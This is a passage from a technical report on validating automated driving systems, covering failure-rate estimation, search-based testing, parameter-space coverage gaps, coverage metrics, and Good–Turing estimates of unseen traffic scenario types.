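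The choice of dangerous moves may be a weak point. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), the software predicts which moves are likely to cause a crash by using a model of human driving in place of the system under test. If the system fails where a human would cope easily, this prediction would not lead the software to create that situation more often. The second weakness in the worked example is similar.

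Outside driving, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often neural networks produce rare outputs. Its method balances making the event more common against keeping the estimate stable. For events with probabilities below one in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random draws. This result is encouraging for driving tests because nothing in it is specific to traffic, but it isn't evidence about them.

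Subset simulation does not require the tester to choose a proposal distribution in advance. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that the method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The tester might first estimate how often the time to collision falls below 2 seconds, then how often it falls below 1.5 seconds in those cases, and so on until a crash. Six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a million, and each step needs only a modest number of runs. But the method finds only crashes that the chosen metric can predict.

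### Searching for failures

To find and fix faults, testers can give a search program the parameter ranges, a simulator and a criticality metric, and have it look for the values with the worst scores. They don't need to know how often each scenario occurs for this.

Evolutionary algorithms do this by imitating breeding. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, applied one to the planning software of Baidu's Apollo. They read the program code to find which driving situations can follow one another, such as lane following and then a stop sign, and used these sequences as starting points. For each one, the algorithm:

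1. makes several copies and randomly alters how the other vehicles behave;
2. simulates each altered scenario and scores how close it came to trouble;
3. records any collision, any case where the car gets stuck and any failure to complete the trip;
4. keeps the highest-scoring scenarios, alters them again and repeats.

In 20,635 tests, Kim and colleagues found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour. They grouped these by hand and traced them to 15 root causes, and when they corrected four of the causes, the faults disappeared. The list of causes is more useful to engineers than the 520 individual cases, but the manual analysis is a drawback of the method. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a similar problem, in which only four of 52 scenarios were distinct and the other 48 differed from them only in objects that did not affect the car's driving.

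Learning-based searches train a model to produce failures. Warner and colleagues used two on the lorry software that had survived 2,000 random runs. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to choose the perception error at each moment, with rewards for causing a collision and for using likely errors. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on random error patterns, keeps the most dangerous 30% of its output, retrains on those and repeats. Each search had 1,000 training runs, which took 9 and 13 hours respectively. Warner and colleagues then tested the trained models:

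| | Random draws | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs ending in a collision | 0 | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |

A high success rate is a poor reason to choose one search method over another. Adaptive stress testing found more collisions than diffusion-based sampling, but it tends to find the same kind of failure repeatedly, and its collisions required much less likely perception errors. The collisions from diffusion-based sampling were more varied and more plausible. Even so, four of the nine were physically unavoidable because the lorry would have had to brake at more than 7 m/s². Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

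A search may also find crashes that could never happen. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) warns that generated crashes may involve relentlessly aggressive drivers who never brake in an emergency, or cars that move in physically implausible ways. It proposes using records of real crashes to guide the simulated drivers. This should make the crashes more believable, but it risks favouring the kinds of crashes that human drivers already have.

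### Finding failures and measuring their rate

The lorry software had no collisions in 2,000 random runs but collided in 94.6% of the runs of one search. The second figure measures how good the search is at causing collisions, so it is consistent with the first. Similarly, about 2.5% of the *SafePlanner* tests revealed hazardous behaviour, but a better search would raise that percentage without Apollo becoming any more dangerous.

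Random draws and importance sampling can estimate a failure rate within a scenario type, because the tester knows how often each scenario appears in the test relative to how often it occurs in traffic. Grids, covering arrays and searches can find failures but do not provide a rate. A tester could weight each grid point by how often similar scenarios occur, but that also requires a measured distribution, and the estimated rate of a rare failure might depend on whether a single point happened to fall among the parameter values that cause it.

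Liu and colleagues use one test to estimate the crash rate, with importance sampling, and another to assess competency, much like a driving test for humans. For the competency test, they took 11,701 recorded cut-ins and graded the possible combinations of gap and relative speed by how hard the car would have to brake. They left out trivial and impossible cases, chose more tests where the risk was high, and ran each one three times. Autoware.Universe passed all 36 cut-in tests, although it overreacted in most of them, and it failed 8 of the 14 competencies overall. Its cut-in results are evidence of skill but don't give a crash rate, because hard cases are much more common in the test than in traffic.

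With a rate, testers can judge whether a failure is rare enough. If cut-ins by a slower car were as frequent as in the Ann Arbor recordings, a vehicle that crashed in one of every 10,000 of them would crash about every 76,000 miles from cut-ins alone. American drivers in 2013 had a police-reported crash of any kind about every 530,000 miles.

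## What parameter sampling leaves untested

Suppose a system handles almost every cut-in but crashes when the automated car is travelling at 30 to 30.7 m/s, the other car is travelling at 20 to 21 m/s and moving sideways at 1 to 1.075 m/s, and the gap is between 24 and 28.75 metres. Each interval is 5% of that parameter's range in the earlier cut-in example. The four intervals form a box that fills 0.05⁴, or 0.000625%, of the parameter space.

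Testers who draw values uniformly at random from the ranges need 160,000 runs on average to hit this box once, and about 480,000 for a 95% chance of hitting it. A grid with ten values per parameter takes 10,000 runs, but its points are 11% of a range apart, so a randomly placed box of this size has only about a 3% chance of containing one. A grid with 21 values per parameter is certain to hit the box, but it takes 194,481 runs.

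If a failure required ten parameters to fall within such narrow intervals, random sampling would take 10 trillion runs on average to find it. If the failure depended on only four of the ten, the average would still be 160,000 runs.

After N random runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N, the same formula as for failure-free miles. For 160,000 runs, the limit is about 1 in 53,000. The system with the small failure box has a 37% chance of completing that many runs without a failure. However, the limit applies only to the distribution that the testers sampled. If real cut-ins fall in the box 100 times as often as uniform samples do, the system will crash in one of every 1,600 cut-ins.

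More runs make a box of this kind easier to find. They don't help if the testers have described the scenario wrongly.

### Effects that have no parameter

If a cut-in scenario has parameters for speed and distance but none for the sun's position, a million runs will all have the same lighting.

Tests of automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function, show how much an unlisted parameter can matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, dresses its standard pedestrian dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Subaru Forester earned the top rating, "superior", in the night-time test with these dummies, and the Honda CR-V earned "advanced".

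Kidd and Spivey (2025) then varied the dummy's clothing in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They drove these two models and a Mazda CX-5 at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing the road in the dark, testing four outfits and three levels of street lighting. The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at any lighting level. Such strips help human drivers recognise a walking person, and road workers wear something similar.

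These were three driver-assistance systems from 2023, and the technology has improved. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports tests by the American motoring organisation AAA in which cars avoided 60% of night-time collisions with pedestrians in 2025, up from none in 2019. But the effect of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Kidd and Spivey suspect that because tests use standard dummies, manufacturers design their software too narrowly around them.

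Testers can sometimes notice that a parameter is missing because the same listed values produce different results. In *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving* (2023), a search program controlled the automated car's speed and a safety distance. The same pair of values gave different outcomes, mostly because of features the program had no data on, such as the shape of the road. Testers could check for missing parameters by repeating each test in varied surroundings and looking for one wherever the results disagree. The check is worth doing, but it cannot reveal a feature that never varies, such as pedestrians' clothing in a simulator that has only one set of clothes for them.

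Some methods deliberately leave out the surroundings. *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (2024) assumes that all the important parameters concern the behaviour of nearby vehicles, an assumption that suits only tests of the planner. Adding parameters helps, but Betschinske and colleagues think a scenario description probably cannot cover every real-world influence.

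### Ranges and combinations estimated from limited data

Even with the right parameters, testers have to choose each parameter's range. Suppose they have recorded 1,000 cut-ins and set each range from the smallest to the largest recorded value. If the next cut-in comes from the same traffic, there is a 1 in 1,001 chance that its gap will be shorter than any recorded. Four parameters have eight such limits, so up to 1 cut-in in 125 will fall outside the tested space.

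A much larger data set reduces the problem but does not remove it. With the 173,692 Ann Arbor cut-ins by a slower car, up to 1 in 22,000 new cut-ins would fall outside the ranges, or about one every 165,000 miles. Many of these would be harmless, for example because the gap was unusually long, but in total they could be about three times as frequent as police-reported crashes.

In simulation, testers can extend the parameter ranges beyond anything in the data. This may reveal failures, but the estimate of how often they would occur in traffic depends on the curve the engineers fit to the data. A normal distribution puts about 1 value in 32,000 more than four standard deviations above the average. A logistic distribution has a similar shape in the middle but puts about 1 in 1,400 there. If the parameter is how hard the other car brakes after cutting in, the estimated frequency of the most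 violent braking is 22 times as high with the logistic curve. A thousand recordings would probably contain no such case, so engineers could not use them to determine which curve is right.

Neurohr and colleagues warn against concentrating tests on the values that are common in traffic. That leaves out unlikely combinations of values, some of which may be dangerous.

Ignoring the link between gap and closing speed would overstate the danger of the Ann Arbor cut-ins, but ignoring a link between parameters can also understate danger. Suppose it rains 10% of the time and the road is slippery exactly when it rains. A program that samples the two conditions independently will combine them in only 1% of runs. If the system crashes once in 1,000 cases with both conditions and never otherwise, the estimated crash rate will be 1 in 100,000, while the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

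Engineers can preserve such links with a Gaussian mixture model, which *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* describes among the ways to estimate distributions from recorded driving. The model represents traffic as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters and keeps the covariance, the tendency of two parameters to rise and fall together. This works well when recordings are plentiful. But if most drivers leave longer gaps at higher speeds while a few reckless ones cut in fast and close, those few need their own cluster, and they may appear in the recordings only a handful of times.

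### When a small change makes a large difference

Testers have to assume something about the points between their tests, and they usually assume smoothness, which means that a small change in a parameter causes only a small change in the result. This lets them extend a result to similar scenarios. Search programs also rely on smoothness when they move from a scenario that nearly failed towards one that might fail.

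The smoothness assumption is reasonable for braking. In the earlier example, shortening the gap from 25 to 24 metres raises the braking needed from 2.9 to 3.0 m/s². The assumption is much less reliable for learned object recognition, which a minor change in the input can disrupt. If the camera stops recognising the other car, the braking falls from 3 m/s² to zero. Betschinske and colleagues report that smoothness does not hold in general and that a survey found no method for assuring it.

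Kidd and Spivey's results include some abrupt changes. These are average reductions in speed before the car reached the dummy, with low beams, and anything below 100% means at least one collision:

| Car and dummy's clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| CX-5, black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| CR-V, black | 0% | 9% | 39% |
| CR-V, white | 0% | 95% | 62% |
| Forester, reflective strips | 100% | 82% | 100% |

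The Forester avoided the dummy in every run except one at 10 lux with reflective strips. A tester who tried only no lighting and 20 lux would have seen no failures and might have assumed that the car could also handle the light levels in between.

One collision in 53 runs is weak evidence of a specific weakness at 10 lux, since the car might also have failed at the other levels with more runs. Kidd and Spivey ran each condition at most three times for each direction of crossing and did not test for statistical significance. The jump in the CX-5's performance between 10 and 20 lux is larger, but a tester with results from only those two levels could not tell where between them it happens.

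Extra tests around each sampled point can reveal some abrupt changes in the car's response. Testers can alter the light, the clothing or the angle slightly and see whether the car still responds. A simulator is good for this if it reproduces what the camera sees, but these tests can find abrupt changes only near the points the testers choose.

### Failures in several places

A system may fail in separate parts of the parameter space for different reasons. For example, it may crash when the gap to the other car is below 16 metres because it brakes too late, and at around 60 metres because its camera and radar give different positions for that car. It drives well between 20 and 55 metres.

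A search program that looks for low times to collision will probably find the first weakness quickly. Shorter gaps lower the time to collision, so the program keeps trying shorter gaps and moves away from the second weakness. Neurohr and colleagues point out that if a search misses such a region entirely, testers can no longer argue that they have tested all the critical versions of the scenario.

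They suggest repeating the search with different starting points and step sizes. How well this works depends on the scores near the hidden region. If a search starting anywhere in 1% of the parameter space leads to the region, about 300 random starts give a 95% chance of finding it. But if the scores don't indicate trouble until the system fails, the search is no better than random draws, which need 480,000 runs for the small box described at the start.

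Some evolutionary algorithms create new tests by mixing the parameters of two dangerous scenarios. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* notes that this assumes the mixture is likely to be even more dangerous. But mixing scenarios with gaps of 10 and 60 metres could produce one with a gap of 35 metres, which may be safe.

*Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification* describes a use for both sampling and search. Sampling points evenly across the whole space, for example with a Halton sequence, can show testers which regions deserve a closer look. A search then finds critical scenarios faster. This is sensible, but both methods can still miss a region smaller than the spacing between the points.

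### Road users who follow a script

A cut-in scenario usually specifies how the other car moves, but in traffic its driver would also respond to the automated car. If the simulated driver follows a fixed path regardless, the test may produce a crash that a human would have prevented. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* collects several studies that checked who was to blame for simulated crashes:

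| How the test controlled other road users | Crashes | Share not attributable to the tested system |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed from random starting positions | 1,109 | 100% |
| Fixed paths (DriveFuzz) | 31 | 32% |
| Movements that depend on the tested car (AV-Fuzzer) | 192 | 79% |
| Strategies from reinforcement learning | 256–290 | 6–37% |

Road users that react to the tested car can still behave unrealistically. AV-Fuzzer's vehicles react to the car, but because the program searches for crashes, they may cut it off in ways that leave it no way to avoid a collision.

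Scripted tests can also miss dangerous interactions. For example, two drivers may reach a narrow gap together, both hesitate, and then both go and collide. A scripted car never hesitates, so this crash will not occur however many times the test is run.

An unsafe system can also pass by chance. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* gives the example of an automated car joining a priority road at constant speed, without reacting to a vehicle already on it. If both travel at the same speed and the danger zone extends 5 metres either side of the merge point, they can collide only if their distances from that point differ by 10 metres or less. If testers draw both distances uniformly at random from 0 to 100 metres, the automated car will pass 81% of the runs.

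The proposed remedy is to test short conflicts in which the automated car has to give way. The other vehicle doesn't have to respond, so it is fair to give it a fixed path that obeys the traffic rules. Testers can then choose distances at which the automated car will crash unless it changes speed. These tests give clear pass-or-fail results for simple junctions, but they don't cover the case of the two hesitant drivers, where the danger comes from each responding to the other.

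### Testing each layer separately

Functional decomposition reduces the number of combinations by dividing the driving task into layers that detect objects, classify them, predict their movements, plan a manoeuvre and carry it out. Engineers derive pass criteria for each layer from a requirement for the whole car, such as avoiding every physically avoidable collision.

Each layer then needs only the parameters that affect it, so testers can leave out the sun's position when testing the planner. They can also test perception once for a group of similar motorway scenarios.

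Testing the system's layers separately takes far fewer tests than testing the whole system. For nine motorway scenarios with assumed parameters and step widths, covering every combination of three parameter values takes 6.8 million tests of the whole system but about 50,000 tests of separate layers. If failures can depend on ten parameters at once, decomposition reduces the number of tests from 670 trillion to 31 trillion, which would still take one computer about a million years at one second per test.

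Decomposition also makes it easier to miss failures that arise between layers. Suppose a vehicle cuts in, and the perception software keeps switching its label between "car" and "van". Either label passes the perception test. The planner also passes its own test, in which the label never changes. But when the two run together, each new label makes the planner restart its prediction, and it brakes too late. Testers therefore still need to test the whole system, which brings back the full number of combinations.

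### Proving a whole region safe

When testers extend a passed test's result to similar, untested scenarios, they in effect assume that the test covers a small region of the parameter space. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) calls this region the test's "coverage volume". The passed tests do not show how wide the region should be, and the number of tests needed depends heavily on its width. With four parameters, filling the space takes 160,000 tests if each covers 5% of every parameter's range, but 100 million if each covers 1%.

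Formal verification replaces this assumption with a proof. In reachability analysis, for example, engineers calculate every state the vehicles could reach within given limits on their behaviour. If none of these states is a collision, the whole region is safe.

A simple proof is possible for the cut-in. Suppose the automated car always starts braking within 0.75 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the other car holds its speed. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by at most 20 metres before the speeds match, as in the earlier braking table, and at lower closing speeds it shrinks by less. Every cut-in with a gap above 20 metres and a closing speed of up to 10 m/s is therefore safe, including any small box within that region.

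But the proof applies to a model of the car. If the camera takes 1.5 seconds to recognise a grey lorry in fog, the car needs 27.5 metres, and it will crash in cases the proof covers. Zhao and colleagues rate formal methods better than sampling and road tests on coverage and on the cost of checking an updated system, but worse than both on the realism of their models.

Formal verification works best for planning and braking, where smoothness is already plausible. It is hardest to apply to learned perception, the part of the system whose smoothness is most in doubt. Engineers could still combine proof with testing by proving that the planner is safe for any recognition delay up to 0.75 seconds, then using tests to estimate how often the camera takes longer. This would give the perception tests a clear pass criterion, though their results would still depend on which fog conditions and lorries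 were sampled.

### Passing the worst case

Testing would be much easier for regulators if a car that passed the hardest version of a scenario could be trusted with all the milder ones. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), a methodological document from the French ministry responsible for transport, calls the hardest versions the "severity envelope". A safe response to these is supposed to ensure a safe response everywhere inside the envelope, for example at lower speeds or in better visibility.

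Under this proposal, the regulator lists broad families of scenarios, and the manufacturer must justify the severity limits it sets within each. The document's lists have no regulatory value. DGITM also doesn't want passing a fixed list of scenarios to count as proof of safety, because that would make the regulator responsible for choosing the right ones.

Finding the envelope takes some work because the most extreme combination of values often makes a collision unavoidable. In the cut-in example, a car doing 15 m/s would pull out 5 metres ahead of one doing 36 m/s, leaving 0.24 seconds before impact. The useful envelope consists of the cases that a good system can only just handle. With four parameters, it has three dimensions, so a grid with 21 values in each takes 9,261 tests instead of the 194,481 needed for the full space.

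A car that passes a hard test can be expected to pass a milder one as long as it responds in the same way. If it avoids a crash at a gap of 16 metres by braking hard, the same braking will also work at 30 metres. But the software may brake for short gaps and change lanes for longer ones, and at 30 metres the car may fail the test by moving into the path of a motorcycle.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* calls the missing property rationality, meaning that a system that passes a harder test also passes easier ones. It also describes determinacy, meaning that a system that completes a manoeuvre from the start can also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots in its tests lacked these properties, so an assessor has good reason to ask for evidence of them before accepting a severity envelope.

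The inference also fails if the people who rank the scenarios misjudge what is difficult for the vehicle. With 20 lux of street lighting, the CX-5 lost 84% of its speed before reaching a dummy in black but none before reaching one with reflective strips. More light and reflective clothing make a pedestrian easier for a human to see, so a case with both looks milder. Ranking scenarios by traffic density can mislead in the same way, because dense traffic may slow everyone down and reduce the danger. Some conditions have no obvious order. Low sun is neither a milder nor a more severe version of heavy rain, so passing a test in one is little evidence that the vehicle would pass in the other.

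DGITM notes that testers can also check the inference directly by choosing concrete scenarios at random inside the envelope. After 3,000 such runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1 in 1,000. If the envelope enclosed most of the parameter space, there would be only about a 2% chance that any of those runs hit the small box where the system from the start of this section crashes.

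## How coverage is measured

Coverage is the share of a stated set that the tests have exercised. 95% coverage means little until the tester explains what the set contains. The set may be a list of scenario types, the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), the parameter space of one scenario, the behaviours of the vehicle or of other road users, or the requirements in the specification.

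### One set of tests, five scores

Suppose a company tests a motorway system in 20 simulated runs, two for each of the ten scenario types on its list. All 20 take place on a dry road in daylight.

| Coverage of | The full set | Exercised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario types | 10 types | 10 | 100% |
| Requirements | 8 requirements in the specification | 6 | 75% |
| Behaviours | Holding speed, braking gently, braking hard, changing lane, stopping after a fault | 3 | 60% |
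| ODD conditions | Dry, rain or fog, each by day or night (6 combinations) | 1 | 17% |
| Parameter space of the cut-in | 4 parameters with 5 intervals each (625 cells) | 2 | 0.3% |

The company could truthfully report any of these scores. If it ran 625 cut-ins instead, one in each cell, it would cover 100% of the cut-in's parameter space but only 10% of the scenario types.

The parameter score depends on how the parameter ranges are divided into cells. Without cells, any finite number of tests would cover 0% of the infinitely many concrete scenarios. With ten intervals per parameter instead of five, there are 10,000 cells, and the 625 cut-ins cover only about 6% of them. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* suggests basing the required number of scenarios on the distance a statistical road test would need, and stresses that everyone involved must accept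 the criterion.

Requirements coverage leaves out any requirement that nobody wrote down, such as stopping for a pedestrian between parked vans.

A higher coverage score also doesn't always mean better tests. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) simulated pedestrians beside a straight 99-metre road. Each run ended once a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid them. When there were few pedestrians, those with more sophisticated decision-making covered fewer situations than those that acted randomly, because they produced a useful test sooner, which ended the run.

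### Scenario types and recorded driving

Engineers who derive scenario types from recorded traffic need to know whether the types describe everything in the recordings, and whether the recordings contain enough examples of each type. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) proposed ways to measure both and tried them on highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways with more than 40,000 km of driving. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car and found about 237,000 scenarios of ten types.

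To check whether the scenario types describe the driving, de Gelder and colleagues calculated the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the other moments, no nearby vehicle was doing anything on the list, or there was no other vehicle. Adding one more type, "no vehicle ahead", would raise the share to 100%. But they point out that using only two types, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", would also give 100% and could still leave out important information.

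A stricter measure is the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. This reached 100% only for vehicles in the same lane and at most 10 metres ahead. Vehicles two lanes away had a main part in none of the ten scenario types. A lorry two lanes away matters if it and the automated car both move into the lane between them. The ten types leave out this case, and a score based on moments would not show the omission.

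To check whether the recordings fill the types, they attached tags to each scenario, such as "lorry" or "nearby vehicle changing lane to the right". The score is

coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of types)

where N is the number of recordings of one type with one tag, n is the number the tester wants, and the sum runs over every pairing of a tag and a type. Taking the smaller of n and N stops a surplus in one pairing from making up for a shortage in another.

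The 18 tags and ten types form 180 pairings, all with at least 10 recordings, so the score for n = 10 is 100%. For n = 100, the published counts give about 97%. One of the pairings that fall short has only 12 recordings. In these, the automated car changes lane with a vehicle behind it in the next lane, while another nearby vehicle changes lane to the right. Testers would surely want more than 12 examples of this, but the shortage lowers the score by only half a percentage point, so the individual counts are more useful than the overall score.

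Improving one of these scores can lower another. For example, adding rare scenario types helps describe more of the driving but creates pairings with few recordings. Errors can also raise a score, such as when the software detects cut-ins that never happened. If the recordings lack a vehicle's path, the score may stay high. De Gelder and colleagues treat such omissions as a separate problem, completeness, and leave its measurement to future work.

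### Traffic scenes as graphs

Tags record which vehicles are present and what they are doing, but are awkward for describing how several vehicles are arranged. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) instead represents a scene as a graph. Each road user is a node, and the links record who is following whom, who is in a neighbouring lane and who is coming the other way. A program then searches the graph for 18 common patterns.

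They compared 17,000 recorded scenes from six American cities with 2,050 scenes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The patterns covered 62% of the nodes overall, so more than a third of the road users did not fit any of them. Some patterns were much rarer in the simulator:

| Pattern | Share of recorded scenes | Share of simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead leaves the lane at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
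| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One vehicle following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |

A tester who checked only whether each pattern occurred would count the first pattern as covered, even though it appeared in only about six of 2,050 scenes (0.3%). Comparing the simulation with real traffic reveals the shortage. It can also reveal gaps within a pattern. For example, when a vehicle had one car ahead and another alongside, the car alongside rarely drove at 12 to 15 m/s in the simulator, although such speeds were common in the recordings.

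Mühlenstädt and Bause generated the simulated traffic largely at random, so these gaps are not necessarily limits of CARLA. The graphs also describe single moments and leave out weather and light. Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to place similar graphs close together. Engineers could then look for gaps without listing patterns first, by searching for recorded scenes that have no simulated scene nearby.

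### What the tester requested and what the simulator produced

In a scripted simulation, the tester usually gets the conditions they asked for. This is less certain with a world model, a neural network that generates the surroundings as the tested car drives through them. A tester may request a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get daytime traffic with no pedestrian. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of coverage. Requested coverage counts what the tester asked for, realised coverage counts what happened in the run, and valid coverage leaves out duplicates and simulator errors.

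Cui and colleagues requested 360 drives, using two planners, six descriptions of the conditions and durations of 5 and 7.5 seconds. The simulator fully produced 304 of them, or 84%. It produced 174 of the 180 shorter drives but only 130 of the 180 longer ones. In one group of longer drives, the planner never responded, so counting requests would have included drives that never tested the planner. Even the 84% may be too high, because they didn't separately check whether the generated images matched the descriptions.

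In a different simulator, they collected 1,219 events that looked dangerous and classified 690 of them as errors of the simulation. They then compared ways of choosing 100 events as evidence:

| Method of choice | Coverage score | Valid failures of the driving system | Simulator errors and invalid cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest coverage | 0.243 | 17 | 58 |
| Their combined method | 0.229 | 99 | 0 |

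When events were selected for coverage alone, more than half of the sample was useless. The combined method's perfect record is less impressive than it seems, because the method penalises events that look like simulator errors, and Cui and colleagues used similar labels to judge its choices. In a check of 141 events, the labels agreed only 41% of the time, mostly because of disagreement about what counts as a duplicate. The check did confirm the labels for simulator errors.

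### Types that nobody has listed

All these scores compare the tests with a list, a grid or a set of recordings, so none can count a scenario type that is missing from all three. *In the Driver's Seat (2026)*, a study of testing practice at several companies, found that practitioners keep adding scenarios from road data and generators but have no established method for deciding when they have enough.

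*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats measuring coverage as a version of the coupon collector's problem, such as estimating how many sealed packets of football stickers a collector must buy before the album is probably full. The stickers correspond to scenario types, and each recorded scenario is one draw.

The engineers don't know how many types there are, so they add an imaginary missing type to the list and choose its frequency, p. They scale down the frequencies of the known types to make room for it. A computer then draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times. The result is the number of recordings needed to see every type with, say, 95% probability. These are rounded results for a city example with six known types:

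| Frequency of the missing type | Scenarios needed (95%) | Scenarios needed (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The 95% column is 3/p, as in the calculation for failure-free miles. If engineers have 50,000 recordings and have listed every type in them, they can be 99% confident that they haven't missed any particular type with a frequency of at least 1 in 10,000, but they can't be that confident about a type with a frequency of 1 in 100,000.

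Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that p is hard to choose in advance. Three of their four example distributions were also invented, so the experiment shows how the calculation works but not how complete any real list is.

### Counting the types seen only once

The coupon-collector method deals with one missing type at a time, but a company also needs to know how often its cars will meet any of the missing types. It can't get this directly from the frequencies in its recordings because, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen (2024)* explains, they give all the probability to types already seen and none to the rest.

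The Good–Turing estimate uses the scenario types that appear exactly once to estimate the chance that the next scenario is of an unseen type. If 12 of 5,000 recorded scenarios are the only one of their type, that chance is about 12/5,000, or 0.24%. A scenario picked at random from the 5,000 has a 12 in 5,000 chance of being of a type missing from the other 4,999. The next scenario on the road is compared with 5,000 scenarios instead of 4,999, so its chance of being of a new type is almost the same. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events (2022)*, Good and Turing developed the idea while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

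The Good–Turing estimate can work well even when many types are missing. Suppose a list omits 200 types, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. After 50,000 recordings, about 79 of them will have appeared, including 61 that appeared exactly once, and 121 will still be missing. Those 121 make up 0.12% of traffic scenarios. For these types, the estimate divides the 61 seen once by the 50,000 recordings, which also gives 0.12%.

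The estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 single sightings. Chance could easily have made that number 7 or 20, which would give estimates of 0.14% or 0.4%. Guarantees that hold for any distribution are far weaker. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate (2023)* quotes a bound which implies that, with 5,000 samples, the unseen share has at most a 5% chance of exceeding its expected value by 2.4 percentage points or more, a margin ten times the estimate.

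The estimate also assumes that the scenarios are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, as *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation (2017)* sets out. Traffic recordings easily violate this assumption. If a lorry sheds its load and ten recorded cars swerve around it, the recordings contain ten scenarios of a new type. Because that type appears ten times rather than once, it adds nothing to the estimate, even though it came from one rare accident. Recordings like highD, where each vehicle is treated in turn as the automated car, are especially prone to this problem. Engineers could reduce it by counting each event once.

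The distribution of scenario types depends on where the cars drive. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenario types found in mountains. The Good–Turing estimate has the same limitation. If all 5,000 recordings come from summer, the 0.24% estimate applies to the next scenario recorded in summer, not to driving in snow.

Both methods are least reliable for rare, dangerous scenario types. A type that occurs once in a million scenarios has a 99.5% chance of being absent from 5,000 recordings. If no type appears exactly once in the recordings, the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is zero, which is clearly too low. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts (2014)* reports that no estimator of the unseen share is consistent for every possible distribution.

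More recording helps, but capturing scenario types as rare as fatal crashes would require recording over distances as long as those needed for road testing. The estimated 0.24% also doesn't measure how dangerous the unseen scenarios are. They could be harmless oddities, such as a car towing a boat backwards, or include most of the fatal situations.

A type that appears only once or twice in the recordings is not well understood either. *Blind-Spot Mass (2026)* extends the Good–Turing idea to situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples. The paper is about machine-learning systems that process sensor data, not driving, but a company could use the same calculation to estimate how often its cars will meet types it has recorded fewer than, say, ten times.

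### Broad types and narrow types

The Good–Turing estimate depends on how finely engineers divide traffic into types, so the same 5,000 recordings can give very different estimates. If "driving" is the only type, no type appears just once and the estimate is zero. If every small difference in speed makes a new type, each recording is the only one of its type and the estimate is 100%.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, examined this effect with the highD recordings. They trained a neural network to sort 9,841 three-second scenarios into categories, using a different number of categories each time. Then they applied Hauer and colleagues' method, with 95% confidence:

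| Categories | Scenarios needed, missing type 1 in 1,000 | Scenarios needed, missing type 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

The 9,841 recordings meet the standard of 1 in 1,000 for 64 categories but not for 128. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that finer categories need more data, which they say contradicts Hauer and colleagues' finding that the number of types made little difference.

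I think the contradiction is mostly not a real one. The method requires collecting scenarios until every known type has appeared again, along with the imaginary one. If one of the 128 categories had a single recording among the 9,841, that category alone would require about 29,500 scenarios, close to the figure in the table. Similarly, with 30 known types, some as rare as 1 in 10,000, Hauer and colleagues needed 46,007 scenarios for an imaginary type with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. But the engineers already know about those rare types. To find out whether they have missed a type with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 scenarios, however many types are on the list. They need the larger numbers if they want new examples of every narrow type.

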